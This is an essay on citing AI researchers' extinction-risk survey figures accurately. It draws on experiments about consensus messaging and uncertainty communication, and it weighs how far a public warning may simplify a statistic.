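In October 2023 AI Impacts invited about 18,500 people who had published at five AI conferences or in one journal to take a survey, and 2,778 (15 percent) did. AI Impacts told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked how likely they thought various long-run outcomes were. Of the 2,704 who answered, 38 percent gave an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The median was 5 percent. On three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, between 41 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance. Researchers who did not reply may think differently. If those who gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 percent chance were one and a half times as likely to reply as others, their share among everyone invited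 would be about 29 percent. The survey answers are personal judgements by people who are not expert forecasters. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and the questions and anonymised answers are public.

The brief loses the most force, but its readers are the most likely to check. Anyone writing a brief now should also look at AI Impacts' 2024 survey, because newer answers to the same question may no longer support "more than a third".

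### The same test for a reassuring headline

Suppose a newspaper prints "Only 3 percent of researchers worry about extinction", based on the University College London survey. The headline drops the word "most" from the question that Karanam and her colleagues asked, and with it the meaning of the number. This is the anorexia mistake again, except that it makes the problem look smaller. The headline also generalises from the few people who answered. A repaired version would be:

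> Asked in 2024 what worried them most about AI, 3 percent of the researchers who answered named existential risk.

The word "only" also has to be removed, because it presents 3 percent as low without giving readers anything to compare it with. The corrected sentence is still mildly reassuring, but it no longer suggests that researchers think the danger is negligible, which is what made the original appealing.

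### Does expert opinion change people's minds?

Citing a survey carefully matters only if audiences pay attention to what experts think. Most experiments that test this are about climate change. Typically, one group reads that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and a control group doesn't.

Researchers report the results as effect sizes, written *d* or *g*, which are the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. At an effect size of 0.5, the average person who read the message scores higher than about 69 percent of the control group. At 0.1, the figure is about 54 percent, and detecting the effect would take a large experiment.

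*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message moderately changed people's estimates of how many scientists agree (an effect of 0.55) but changed their own beliefs much less (0.12). Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. The effect was 0.47 on perceived consensus, 0.06 to 0.10 on beliefs about climate change, and 0.05 on worry, which was too small to distinguish from zero. They found no direct effect on support for public action.

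They also tested a more urgent message, which added that 88 percent of the climate experts in a survey call climate change a crisis. It worked no better than the plain one. This is only one experiment on one subject, but it gives some reason to doubt that a scarier version of a statistic must be more persuasive.

The dispute is mainly about support for action. According to the "gateway belief model", learning that scientists agree makes people more likely to believe in the problem, then to worry about it, and then to support doing something about it. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and found a significant effect on support through this chain. Both results can be right, because an effect that passes through several small steps may be real but too weak to show up when researchers compare support in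 the two groups directly.

The chain relies partly on the fact that people who believe and worry more also tend to support action more, but this correlation may not be causal. In the case of vaccines, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link* reports that a consensus message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by around 10 percentage points, but found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination. A speaker can expect one statistic to correct an audience's picture of expert opinion, but shouldn't expect it to do much more.

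### When the experts are divided

The message "97 percent of climate scientists agree" works by correcting people who underestimate how much scientists agree. "More than a third of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance" describes a disagreement, because it also means that most of them gave a lower number. Hearing it could make people more or less worried, depending on what they assumed before.

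*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (Kerr and Wilson, 2018) shows that citing a survey figure can raise or lower people's estimates of expert agreement, depending on what they had guessed beforehand. The researchers told some psychology students in New Zealand that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and told others that only 63 percent do. Both groups had guessed about 79 percent. The first group's average estimate rose to 92 percent and the second group's fell to 67, although 63 percent is still a clear majority. When the researchers used the same 63 percent figure for the safety of genetically modified food, the average didn't move, because those students had already guessed 64.

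"More than a third" should alarm a listener who thought no serious researcher worried about extinction, but it might reassure someone who concluded from the September 2026 coverage that most researchers expect a catastrophe.

Reporting disagreement among experts can also weaken a message. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) covers 48 experiments and finds that most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from presenting uncertainty as a conflict among scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of saying that half of experts see a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease while the other half deny it. Sources tend to lose more credibility when they report such a split than when they report that experts agree the matter is uncertain. The damage is usually slight. In *A Meta-Analysis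 Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) put the effect of expert disagreement on attitudes at −0.12 and found no effect on credibility.

A speaker can avoid this problem by citing something the researchers do agree on. Gizmodo reported that the 2023 respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should get higher priority, but were split over whether AI progress should speed up or slow down. A speaker who wants more money for safety research can therefore cite something much closer to a consensus than a speaker who wants to slow AI down can.

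### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers often leave out the caveats because they fear an audience will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments and one on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third group read, instead of a range, that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

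Average trust in the number was 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the drop with the vague sentence was statistically significant. The vague sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, while the range did not. In a second experiment, a range twice as wide didn't make people see the number as more uncertain.

Later studies mostly support this. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people Covid-19 figures and found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies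 showed no effect. They caution that most of the studies used invented situations without a real communicator, so the results may not apply to a well-known activist on a stage.

*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), an article in *Science* about the American public health agency, offers some evidence on the other side. It reports that framing the subject in terms of uncertainty raised doubts and made people less willing to be vaccinated. But making uncertainty the theme of a message is different from putting a range around one number. For a speaker, "about 15 percent of those invited took part" is probably a safer caveat than "surveys like this have their limits", and it is more informative.

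### How far may a warning simplify?

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists who want public support feel pressure to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts. He said each of them has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added that he hoped this meant being both, but his critics often left that line out when they quoted him.

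The case for simplifying survey results is stronger than its opponents usually admit. Every statistic leaves something out, and listeners act on the direction and rough size of a danger, not on the wording of a survey question. If a sensible person would support the same safety tests whether the worried share is 38 percent or 50, the difference hasn't misled them about what to do. Exaggeration is also the less serious error. It may waste money and delay useful products, while a warning so careful that nobody listens could contribute to an irreversible disaster. Blunt numbers also get attention. In September 2026 they turned what Axios called an "esoteric debate" into a "gut-level question" for lawmakers and investors.

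Everyone with a cause believes they are pushing people in the right direction. An anti-vaccine campaigner could defend a false statistic with the same argument, so the rule is useless to a listener who doesn't yet know whom to believe. Listeners also can't check most of what a speaker tells them about a technical subject. If they check one number and find it inflated, they have good reason to discount the rest, and people who would rather do nothing get an excuse. Weiss-Blatt could call the whole claim false because it left out real qualifications.

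An experiment on 800 people supports part of this. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed participants an announcement from a fictitious health authority that a new Covid-19 vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation, then told them that new data had shown a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. But this was an honest mistake, and people may well judge an exaggeration more harshly.

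It is less clear that public criticism of a statistic does lasting damage to the campaigner who used it. Melanie Mitchell criticised the ten percent claim in April 2023, yet Harris met Biden in June and spoke to senators in September. Those meetings don't show that they believed him, but nobody seems to have excluded him because of the statistic.

Simplifying is easiest to defend when the accurate version would fail to get the point across. That defense is hard to make here, because the corrected sentence for a speech is only 17 words longer than Harris's and is still alarming.
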